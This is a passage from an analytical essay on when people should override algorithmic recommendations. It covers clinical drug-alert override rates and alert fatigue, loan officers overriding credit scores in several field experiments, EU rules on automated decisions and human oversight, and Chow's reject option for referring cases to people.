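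### Facts that the rules do not use

The most common fact missing from the software's inputs is that the patient has already taken the drug safely. Other warnings come from mistaken allergy records. In a case from *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), somebody had entered a severe reaction to seafood as an iodine allergy, so the software warned against amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine.

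Kidney-function rules compare a test result with a threshold, such as 50 millilitres a minute for the diabetes drug metformin. The result can dip below the threshold for a few days and then recover, and such dips account for most of the justified overrides in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. A doctor may also have arranged blood tests or heart monitoring that make a risky drug combination acceptable. For a dying patient who receives only comfort care, relief from pain or agitation can matter more than the danger described in the warning.

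These facts are much more common than Meehl's broken leg, and the Alabama hospital's computers already hold some of them. The hospital records every dose it gives, for example, but its allergy rules do not use those records. When the same fact justifies thousands of overrides, the designer should add it to the rule, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl recommended for recurring facts.

### How often doctors override and how often reviewers agree

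A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-safety warnings. Rates are still high. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug-interaction warnings and found an average rate of 79.8%. In Alabama, doctors overrode 98.9% of allergy warnings. Rates tend to be lower where unimportant warnings have been removed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that doctors in primary-care practices that had removed them overrode 60% of 24,849 interaction warnings.

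Researchers usually judge whether overrides are justified by having pharmacists or doctors read the patient's chart and apply criteria written in advance. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) collected 23 studies of overrides in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Two of them show how much the results vary. Karen Nanji and colleagues studied outpatients between 2009 and 2011, and another team studied six intensive-care units at a Boston hospital in 2016 and 2017.

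| Type of warning | Outpatients: overridden | Outpatients: overrides judged appropriate | Intensive care: overridden | Intensive care: overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 84% | 83% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 92% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 97% | 88% |
| Age | 79% | 39% | 2% | 14% |

Reviewers agreed with most overrides of allergy warnings in both outpatient and intensive care, which suggests that the allergy rules and records are poor. They agreed with most overrides of kidney warnings in intensive care but few in outpatient care, partly because about half of the intensive-care overrides were for potassium or magnesium supplements, where the warnings were clinically unimportant. In a later study of hospital inpatients by Nanji's team, reviewers approved 62% of overrides of interaction warnings, 96.5% for allergy warnings and 98%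 for duplicate-drug warnings.

Pairs of reviewers agree closely in these studies, but that shows only that they apply the same criteria consistently. Different criteria or samples can give very different results. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers the same three years as Nanji's outpatient study, but its reviewers approved 68% of interaction overrides, compared with 12% in Nanji's, although they sampled only the doctors who overrode most often. The lowest approval rate for interaction overrides in Poly's review is 0%, but it comes from just 15 overrides in which the doctor had called the warning inaccurate. Reviewers also rely on the chart, so they may count a sound override as a mistake if the doctor never wrote down the reason for it.

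### Judgement, poor warnings or habit

Doctors in the Boston intensive-care units overrode 88.5% of 24,231 warnings. Reviewers examined 2,448 of the overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. The researchers had chosen particular kinds of warning, but if the same share holds for all the overrides, doctors rightly dismissed about 72 of every 100 warnings, wrongly dismissed 16 and accepted 12.

Reviewers judge only whether an override suited the patient, so these figures could reflect either fairly good judgement or pure habit. If all 12 accepted warnings were necessary, the doctors heeded 12 of the 28 necessary warnings and never changed an order without good reason. But suppose only 18 in 100 warnings are necessary, and a doctor accepts 12 at random and dismisses the rest unread. About 82% of that doctor's overrides will also be appropriate, because 82% of the warnings were unnecessary.

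Poor warnings lead doctors to override more often. When a doctor at a Boston hospital replaced one blood thinner with another, the software treated the old one as still active and warned about the combination. The hospital had switched in 2015 from its own carefully tailored software to a commercial product, and the number of warnings rose about fivefold.

One way to tell whether doctors dismiss warnings out of habit is to compare override rates across kinds of warning. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) reason in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that similarly high rates for every kind would suggest that doctors have stopped paying attention. If rates differ, doctors may instead be misjudging particular warnings, or the designers may have presented them badly. The Boston doctors accepted nearly all the warnings about drugs unsuitable for older patients, so by this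 test they were not dismissing every warning unread.

The Alabama overrides look more like habit. Doctors overrode 98.5% of warnings about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. They overrode 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when the hospital had no record that the patient had. If doctors overrode most warnings because they knew the patient tolerated the drug, the rate should have been clearly lower in the second group. Doctors there also told the researchers informally that they often expect a warning and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it. But nearly all the warnings may have been unnecessary in both groups, since most were not about the drug on the patient's allergy list.

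By contrast, *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that the odds of a clinician accepting an interaction warning were only 0.03 times as high if the patient had already received the drug. For example, if clinicians accepted half of the warnings about new drugs, they would accept about 3% of those about drugs the patient had already received. They may have been using what they knew about the patient, or renewing old prescriptions without much thought. A chart review could help to separate the two explanations by checking whether the patient had done well on the drug.

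The count of accepted warnings can overstate how often doctors follow them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that many doctors cancelled an order after a warning and then entered it again, so the study counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

### Alert fatigue and the warning that matters

Alert fatigue means that doctors respond less to warnings because they see too many, or too many irrelevant ones. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* describes two possible causes. Doctors may be overloaded with more information than they have time to handle, or they may become desensitised to a warning they have seen many times. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* adds that fatigue from one type of warning may spread to others, so useless allergy warnings could make doctors less attentive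 to warnings about dangerous drug interactions.

Researchers have seldom measured fatigue directly. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which was based on the number of warnings. They propose looking for a lasting fall in the share of warnings that doctors handle appropriately. That would be much better evidence than a rising override rate. The override rate for allergy warnings at two large medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, but the warnings could have become less relevant in that time. In the outpatient kidney study, prescribers who had triggered more than 20 kidney warnings overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for everyone else. Fatigue could explain the difference, but these prescribers may also have had more patients whose kidney problems they already knew about.

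A doctor who has dismissed hundreds of needless warnings may dismiss a necessary one in the same way. All five studies in Poly's review that looked at harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides. In the Boston units, a possible or definite drug injury followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. One patient whose heart tracing was already abnormal received the antidepressant trazodone despite a warning that it could interact with an HIV drug. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later, and reviewers thought the override might have contributed.

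The sixfold difference is less conclusive than it appears. Reviewers classed only four of the 56 injuries as definite, and many of the others were abnormal heart tracings. The patients were also very ill, and their doctors may have had to take greater risks with the sickest. Judging by the rates, about 43 of the 56 injuries followed appropriate overrides, because those were much more common.

It's also unclear how much harm doctors would prevent by accepting more of the existing warnings. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found eight suitable studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction warnings modestly changed what doctors prescribed, but did not produce a statistically significant reduction in the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The odds fell by an estimated 14%, with a plausible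 range from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a more favourable review, covered 69 studies of many kinds of warning, almost all of which reported better prescribing.

### Making warnings harder to override

A hospital can reserve its strongest warnings for the most dangerous prescriptions. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital with three levels of warning. The mandatory level stopped 97% of the prescriptions it flagged, the middle level 54% and simple reminders 1%.

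That makes the mandatory level effective but risky, because a doctor who knows a decisive outside fact may be unable to act on it in time. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes a warning that made it almost impossible to order the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Four patients who needed treatment immediately had clinically important delays. A hospital that blocks orders therefore needs a very quick way to make exceptions, just as an Australian assessor would need one for a person with a fast-moving disease.

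### Using override reasons to repair the rules

Hospitals could use doctors' reasons for overriding warnings to find faulty rules, but most of those reasons reveal very little. In Alabama, doctors gave the reason "Interaction noted, will take precautions" for 43% of overrides, and reported that the allergy information was wrong for fewer than one in 200. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons and gave little insight into alert fatigue. The Boston researchers suggest linking such answers to an action. For example, choosing "Will monitor" for a combination involving the heart drug digoxin would trigger an order for a blood test for digoxin levels.

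The 2018 study of the override reason "Inaccurate warning" tested whether a more specific answer is useful. Doctors chose this reason for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers checked the 93 that involved doses, allergies or interactions and judged 61 appropriate. They judged 40 of the 48 allergy overrides appropriate, including 30 in which the patient had tolerated the drug before. But all 15 of the interaction warnings that doctors called inaccurate were correct. A hospital should therefore use these reasons to decide which rules to examine, rather than delete a rule whenever doctors complain about it.

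Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy records after overriding the warning. The next doctor to order the same drug would probably have seen the same mistaken warning. The hospital's previous software had offered to remove a wrong allergy during the override, when the doctor was already thinking about it. Restoring that option would be an easy improvement.

The Alabama hospital could also add a patient's earlier doses to its rules. Masud and colleagues estimate that this could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of allergy warnings. The higher figure includes patients whose only dose came before the allergy was recorded, and that dose may have caused the reaction. The lower figure is safer because it includes only patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. Even then, the software would need to check that the patient had not reacted to the later dose, because doctors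 who override warnings out of habit may have given the drug without judging it safe.

The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends a standing group to track override rates and user feedback and decide which warnings to edit or remove. It also advises hospitals to limit drug-interaction warnings to severe risks.

### Filters that learn from records and models that read notes

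Machine-learning filters can reduce the number of warnings. Graafsma and colleagues searched the literature in May 2023 and found ten studies of them, but only two had put the AI-based warnings into hospital practice, and none had tested its model on data from another institution.

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* gives results from Sheba Medical Center in Israel, which uses a machine-learning system called MedAware. MedAware generated close to 100 times fewer warnings than the hospital's old rules. Its warnings were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many changes in prescriptions. The last figure is probably a rate per warning. If so, total changes fell to about a twelfth, and the benefit to patients depends on whether the lost changes mattered.

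*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a live test of a filter for shingles-vaccine reminders. The filter removed 42% of the reminders, while the number that clinicians acted on or otherwise responded to each day stayed about the same. Suppressing an unnecessary vaccine reminder is fairly harmless, but a drug-safety filter would need stricter testing.

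In the outpatient kidney study, doctors overrode 78% of the warnings, but reviewers considered only 29% of the overrides they checked appropriate. A filter trained to hide the warnings that those doctors usually override would therefore hide many that they should have heeded. Its designers should train it on reviewers' judgements or patient outcomes instead, although both are much more expensive to collect than records of overrides.

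Language models can help with facts that are in clinical notes but not in the inputs to the warning rules. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, used one to summarise the comments clinicians write when they override a warning, so that designers could improve the rules. Liu later worked on a system at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that reads clinical notes to improve advice about statins, which lower cholesterol. According to VUMC News' *AI finds patient-level statin barriers in clinical notes* (2026), the system found a recorded intolerance in 6.4% of adult patients, a medical reason to avoid statins in 0.7% and a decision to turn down or put off treatment in 2.9%. Software could use this information to stop recommending statins to these patients, though the figures do not show whether doctors would then pay more attention to the remaining advice.

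A doctor may need to override a model even when the decisive fact is in the patient record it was given, because the model may use the record badly. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a language-model system on the records of 277 patients in north-west England. The system's main weaknesses were being too confident when the facts were uncertain, applying standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, and misunderstanding how the health service delivers care in practice. Lack of knowledge about drugs was a less common problem.

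## Loan officers' overrides and the European rules on credit scores

Doctors at some hospitals dismiss more than 90% of drug-safety warnings, but American bank examiners have reportedly become suspicious when loan officers overrode 10% of credit scores. A credit score estimates how likely somebody is to repay a loan, based on recorded facts such as past payments and current debts. The lender picks a cutoff, approves applicants who score above it and refuses those below. An officer who approves somebody below the cutoff makes a low-side override, and one who refuses somebody above it makes a high-side override.

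Many applicants never meet a loan officer who could override the model. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that American mortgage lenders now use automated underwriting for most applications.

### How much an outside fact has to change

Suppose a lender earns $100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $900 on one that the borrower doesn't. If p is the chance of default, lending is profitable on average when (1 − p) × 100 is more than p × 900, or when p is below 10%. The lender therefore sets the cutoff at the score where one borrower in ten defaults. To justify lending to an applicant whose score implies a 14% risk, a loan officer needs an outside fact that cuts the risk by nearly 30%, from 14% to 10%.

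A signed contract for a new job could justify overriding a credit score. The officer can phone the employer to verify it, income clearly affects repayment, and a score based on past borrowing doesn't include a salary that starts next month. The contract is still less decisive than a hip cast, because people lose new jobs and some people with good salaries don't pay their debts.

A large unpaid hospital bill from a single accident is a weaker reason to override. It may be a poor guide to how someone handles ordinary debts, but such bills are common, so designers can change how the model treats them for everybody. The three big American credit bureaus partly did so in 2022 and 2023, when they stopped reporting medical debts that people had paid off or that were under $500.

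An error in an applicant's credit file, such as another person's missed payments, is a wrong input, and the credit bureau should normally correct it. But an American bureau generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and a house seller may not wait that long. A loan officer who has bank statements that prove the mistake has a good reason to override the score in the meantime.

### What bank examiners look for

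In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on scoring models that told managers to review tracking reports, "including the performance of overrides". To do that, a bank has to record whether the officer approved or declined the applicant against the score, the officer's reason, and whether the borrower later defaulted. Suppose its officers approve 200 people whose scores imply a 14% risk of default. If about 28 default, the officers have found nothing that the score missed. If only 16 do, they have probably picked out some real exceptions. A small bank with 20 such loans would expect about three defaults, which is too few to tell whether its officers chose well or were lucky.

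High-side overrides are much harder to grade, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. The same gap weakens the scores, because their designers have to guess how refused applicants would have behaved. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* describes how some large lenders tried an expensive remedy, approving everyone for a short period but setting low credit limits for the people they would normally have refused.

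The OCC's examiners had seen several problems, including inconsistent use of scoring models, "including excessive overrides". The bulletin's list of problems does not define "excessive". BankersOnline's *Question & Answer*, an undated column for bankers, says that examiners informally used an override rate of 10% as a guideline for when to look for discrimination, though it was not in their written procedures. Developers of probation tools recommend the same figure as a ceiling. An examiner can use it to decide where to look, but a rate of 12% could result from either a poor model or poor judgment by the officers.

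Even a perfectly calibrated formula will be wrong about a professor in a hip cast, so another BankersOnline column goes too far in arguing that a scoring system that works should need no overrides. The column's point about discrimination is better. An officer who knows a 37-year-old white man might override the system's refusal for him, but not for a 64-year-old Hispanic woman with the same score. The officer could be right about the man and still treat the woman unfairly, because nobody looked for equally good facts about her. Checking that each override has a true and relevant reason would not reveal this. The bank would also have to compare how often applicants with similar scores get an override, and how hard its officers look for reasons to grant one.

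### A slider for companies that lend to their customers

In *Machine + Man* (2019; final version 2020), Costello, Down and Mehta tested what happens when lenders can override a recommendation more easily. The lenders were 428 companies that sold goods to other businesses on trade credit, which let the buyers pay later. They subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time. The platform turned each prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit limit. Each lender had more than 7,000 customers on average, so few could have assessed them all by hand.

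At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got a slider that started at the recommended limit. The platform told them to move it up or down to include their "expertise and private information". The other half still saw a fixed number. All lenders could already depart from the recommendation to some extent, but some needed a senior manager's approval. Moving the slider changed the figure in the credit report that many lenders had to file, which made an override much easier to get past their employer's controls.

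The platform did not save the slider's positions, so the researchers compared what each customer owed with what the model had recommended. The average gap was already 62%, and it grew by 18% more among lenders with the slider than among the others. Lenders with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total.

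Over the next two months, the share of credit that customers paid late fell by 13% more for lenders with the slider. Fewer of their loans went to debt collectors, and their customers' average score from another credit bureau improved by two to three points more. These lenders got better results even though they had moved money towards customers the model rated as riskier. This is some of the best evidence in any field that overrides can improve decisions, because chance determined which lenders got the slider.

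The benefit came almost entirely from privately owned customers with no social-media accounts. Lenders with the slider did no better than those without it when assessing publicly listed companies or private ones that used social media. Costello and colleagues conclude that people add most where public information is scarce. They chose these groups after the experiment, using earlier theory, and ran a separate statistical search for the groups with the largest effects to guard against picking favourable ones.

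Lenders with the slider did worse on late payment when a customer had many other suppliers. They may have been offering generous credit to win business, since their sales orders rose by 68% more than those of the other lenders. That is a surprisingly large effect for a change that left total credit the same, and the order data don't show which customers the extra sales came from. If they were trying to win business, their overrides resemble those of a judge who accepts a forecast but has a different aim, because the model was built to predict late payment and the suppliers wanted to make money.

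The experiment doesn't show which facts the lenders used. Some had recorded comments about their customers, and were more likely to have done so where they later departed furthest from the model. One customer had written, "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys". A supplier who has dealt with the writer for years may know whether to believe this, but anyone can make such a promise, and it is much weaker evidence than a signed contract. Two months is also a short time to judge credit. Costello was on the platform's advisory board.

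### Car loans, where the machine did better

Another randomised experiment had the opposite result. A large American car lender began randomly assigning each application to an automated system or to human underwriters. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, followed about two million applications, which led to around 140,000 loans. Loans underwritten by the automated system were 10.2% more profitable than those underwritten by humans. Their borrowers paid interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher, yet were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default.

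The underwriters did particularly badly near one of the lender's limits. High-risk borrowers who wanted a loan of more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and paid a higher rate. Just below that limit, an underwriter could offer a risky borrower a competitive rate without asking anyone. The lender was competing with others for these loans, so underwriters who wanted to win them had a reason to approve them. The borrowers they approved just below the limit had lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies than those the machine approved there. After three years, the default rate on the machine's loans in this group was about 8 percentage points lower.

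This comparison of underwriters with a machine did not test overrides, because the underwriters did not start from the machine's recommendation. It does show how officers can use discretion to serve their own aims. An underwriter who stretched a rule to win a deal could easily describe the decision as an exception for a promising customer.

The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters matched the machine on simple, low-risk loans but did much worse on riskier and more complex ones. This seems to conflict with the slider experiment, where discretion helped with the customers about whom least was known. The results probably differ because the suppliers had dealt with those customers, while a car underwriter mostly had the application that a dealer sent in. A hard case is a good reason to involve a person only if that person has information about it beyond the model's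 inputs.

### A Chinese lender that brought its loan officers back

A lender to small businesses in Zhejiang, China, let an AI system make every lending decision from 2021 until mid-2023, then put loan officers back in charge of the final decision. A new 24% cap on interest rates meant the AI could no longer charge very risky borrowers more, and the company wanted customers it had less data on. Its AI uses over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and must record the reasons for the decision.

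*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of them. Officers also lent larger amounts than it advised, at lower rates and for longer. The average profit was 13,153 yuan a loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the company had followed the AI. The officer's decision reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

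That average is weak evidence for the officers, because nobody knows what would have happened under the AI's decisions. For applications that the AI would have refused, the researchers assumed that the money would have gone to someone else at the average interest rate, but they used the actual borrower's repayment record. The comparison therefore leaves out any losses the AI would have avoided by refusing bad borrowers. Few borrowers in the sample failed to repay, which limits this error, but that is partly because of how the company collects debts. It may contact a defaulter's relatives and business associates to shame the person into paying. A lender that could not do this might lose much more by approving people below the cutoff.

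The officers' notes are more informative than the average, and contain some good examples of outside facts. One borrower's debts had grown because of building work on a family home, which was now finished. Another expected to settle a legal dispute within two months, after which the business would start bringing in cash. A third had a son who strongly supported the business and might help to repay the loan. The researchers compared loans with and without such notes, and did the same for circumstances likely to distort an officer's judgement:

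| Feature of the loan or decision | Difference in the officer's contribution to profit, per 100 yuan lent |
|---|---|
| Notes mention family support | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | −0.23 |
| Officer asked for information the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
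| Officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.00 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

The harmful influences are mostly larger than the useful ones. When an officer came from the borrower's hometown, favouritism apparently did more harm than any extra knowledge of the borrower did good.

Chen and colleagues are less convincing when they treat the other loans and the requests for information as signs of algorithm aversion. An officer may ask for a business's accounts because something in the interview did not match the AI's report, as a careful officer should. Borrowers with several loans may be harder for people to assess.

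In July 2024 the company began evaluating officers on how many of their loans defaulted as well as how many they approved. Notes about family support and business prospects then became more closely linked to profit, and the harm from hometown ties largely disappeared. But the harm associated with algorithm aversion, fatigue and lagging behind colleagues grew. Making officers answer for defaults seems to have reduced favouritism without teaching them when to trust the AI.

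### Overrides that need no outside fact

In another field experiment, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, gave loan evaluators either limited or rich information about applicants, and either showed or hid the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators working with the algorithm made better decisions than evaluators or the algorithm alone. They were most likely to correctly disagree with the algorithm when the factors it highlighted were inconsistent with one another.

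Lu told ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from fairly few corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the rationale barely changed how often they overrode the algorithm, but made their overrides more accurate. The evaluators turned away fewer people who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who would default.

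These results are more encouraging than the trial in which images explaining a biased AI did not help hospital clinicians. A list of reasons for a loan decision is probably easier to check than a coloured patch on an X-ray. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, also found that evaluators at a microloan company did best when they had both a lot of information and explanations. But an evaluator who spots a contradiction has found a fault in how the model used its inputs. When the inputs omit a job contract, the model's reasons can be consistent and still lead to the wrong answer.

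### When a credit score counts as a decision

European law addresses overrides through protections for the applicant. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that significantly affect a person if they are "based solely on automated processing". According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, lawyers had long worried about the word "solely", because a company could argue that the article didn't apply if an employee had clicked the final button.

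The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit agency. A bank refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

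The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted in Michalsons). It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It also wanted to close a gap in protection. The bank generally could not explain the score because it lacked the information, and the agency would otherwise have had no duty to explain it (Matheson, *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*).

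The judgment makes low-side overrides legally important. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores, the score is in effect the decision, but if it refuses 60 after looking at their circumstances, the score is probably one consideration among several. An American examiner may worry that a bank overrides its scores too often, while a European court may treat very rare overrides as evidence that nobody is really deciding. However, the Court set no percentage, and a bank with an excellent model might have few good reasons to override it. If a European bank approved a few low scorers just to appear independent, that would not help anyone else.

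Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle on automated decisions, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. But Article 22 allows automated credit decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the applicant has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can ask for human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision. This gives someone with a new job contract a chance to show it to a person, though Article 22 sets no standard for how carefully that person must look at it.

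The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers more decisions. It lets consumers ask for human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if an officer makes the final decision. They can obtain an explanation, give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. For most people with a decisive fact outside the model's inputs, this is likely to be more useful than arguing about whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

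### The explanation a refused applicant can demand

An applicant who doesn't know what a score includes can hardly point out what it omits. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on access to this information in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated them a poor credit risk.

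The Court held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

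An explanation of this kind helps most when the inputs are wrong. Someone who learns that three missed payments caused the refusal can prove that the payments were another person's. The explanation helps less directly when a fact is outside the inputs, because the company has to explain only the data it used. But an applicant who sees that the score was based only on past income can work out that it left out next month's salary.

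### The power to disregard an output

The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating the person who uses the score. It classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse the output. Under Article 26, a bank using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

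A European lender therefore could not copy Australia's ban on overrides in home care. The duty to be aware of automation bias is weaker, because awareness doesn't prevent the bias, as the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests. Article 14 also doesn't require a lender to collect facts beyond the model's inputs. An officer with full authority to override but only five minutes per file and no contact with the applicant would have little to base an override on.

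None of this binds lenders yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of high-risk systems, which includes credit scoring, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act*.

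### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks laws like Article 14 may do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and objected that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms by giving false reassurance that somebody will catch the mistakes. An agency can then adopt a system it could not otherwise defend, and blame the employee in charge when it fails. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes his observation that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

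The evidence from probation, bail and medicine largely supports his view of people's abilities. The evidence from lending is more mixed, since the suppliers with a slider and the evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons both improved on the model. But many overseers lack the useful information or visible contradiction that these people had.

His objection about legitimacy is harder to test, because it concerns what agencies would have done without an oversight policy. The history of Article 22 makes the objection plausible. A law that restricts only fully automated decisions gives a company a reason to add an employee who approves whatever the computer recommends. The SCHUFA judgment weakens that incentive by making the restriction depend on how the lender behaves in practice.

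Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would be a sensible test for lenders too, although a private bank has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval.

Other scholars think human oversight can be worthwhile even if it seldom improves accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person may be there to explain a decision, to treat the applicant with dignity or to take responsibility. They want lawmakers to specify which of these roles the person should fill and to design the job accordingly. An applicant may reasonably value a conversation with a loan officer even if the officer ends up agreeing with the score. That does not answer Green's objection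 if the bank presents the officer as a safeguard against errors.

Johann Laux, who studies AI regulation at Oxford, argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that good institutions can make overseers more reliable, for example by having others check their work. Defenders of the AI Act can add that, besides Article 14, it sets requirements for a system's data, accuracy and risk management. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on someone measuring whether the overseers help, as the OCC asked American banks to do with their overrides. The AI Act requires lenders to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. Many borrowers who eventually default are still paying at that point, so a lender that kept the logs no longer than required would delete them before it could learn which overrides were right.

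## Statistical methods for sending a case to a person

A loan officer with five minutes for each file can't search every case for a decisive fact. Since the 1950s, researchers have worked on methods for software to pick out the cases that need a closer look. These methods catch several kinds of error, but even a better algorithm couldn't detect a decisive fact that is missing from its inputs.

### Why identical inputs get identical outputs

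Like the cinema formula in the first section, a calibrated model can be right about a group but wrong about its exceptions. Suppose it gives a 40% risk of reoffending to 10,000 prisoners with identical inputs. A hundred of them have an illness, missing from the inputs, that lowers their true risk to 2%. The true risk for the other 9,900 is 40.4%.

The score and the model's confidence in it depend only on the inputs, so they are the same for all 10,000 prisoners. Any rule r(x) that uses only the inputs to decide who needs human review also can't distinguish between them. It can refer everybody, refer nobody or choose at random, and a random tenth would include only about ten of the hundred who are ill. More training data would make the 40% estimate more precise but wouldn't help identify who is ill.

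The exception is a fact with a proxy in the inputs. If the inputs also included how often each prisoner had been in the prison hospital, the model could learn to give ill prisoners lower scores.

People face a similar limit when they decide which cases to hand to an AI system. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* that people, too, treat cases as the same when they see the same features in them.

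### Ambiguous cases, unusual cases and blank fields

The oldest method is the reject option, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. It allows abstention, which means that the model refuses to answer or refers the case to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes out Chow's rule for yes-or-no questions. Let a mistake cost 1 and an abstention cost c, and let p be the probability that the answer is yes. The model then answers:

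- yes if p > 1 − c
- no if p < c
- nothing if p is between c and 1 − c.

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of c, and p is the probability that "yes" is correct. Answering "yes" then has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is lower than the loss from abstaining only if 1 − p is less than c. With c = 0.2, the model answers only when it is more than 80% sure. Selective prediction, a closely related method, limits the share of cases on which the model may abstain instead of assigning a loss to each abstention.

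At c = 0.2, Chow's rule refers all 10,000 prisoners, because their score of 40% falls between the cutoffs of 20% and 80%. The hundred ill prisoners get a human review only because everyone with the same inputs does. In Meehl's example, the formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema. This is above the 80% cutoff, so the rule predicts that he will go, and nobody checks whether he is in a cast.

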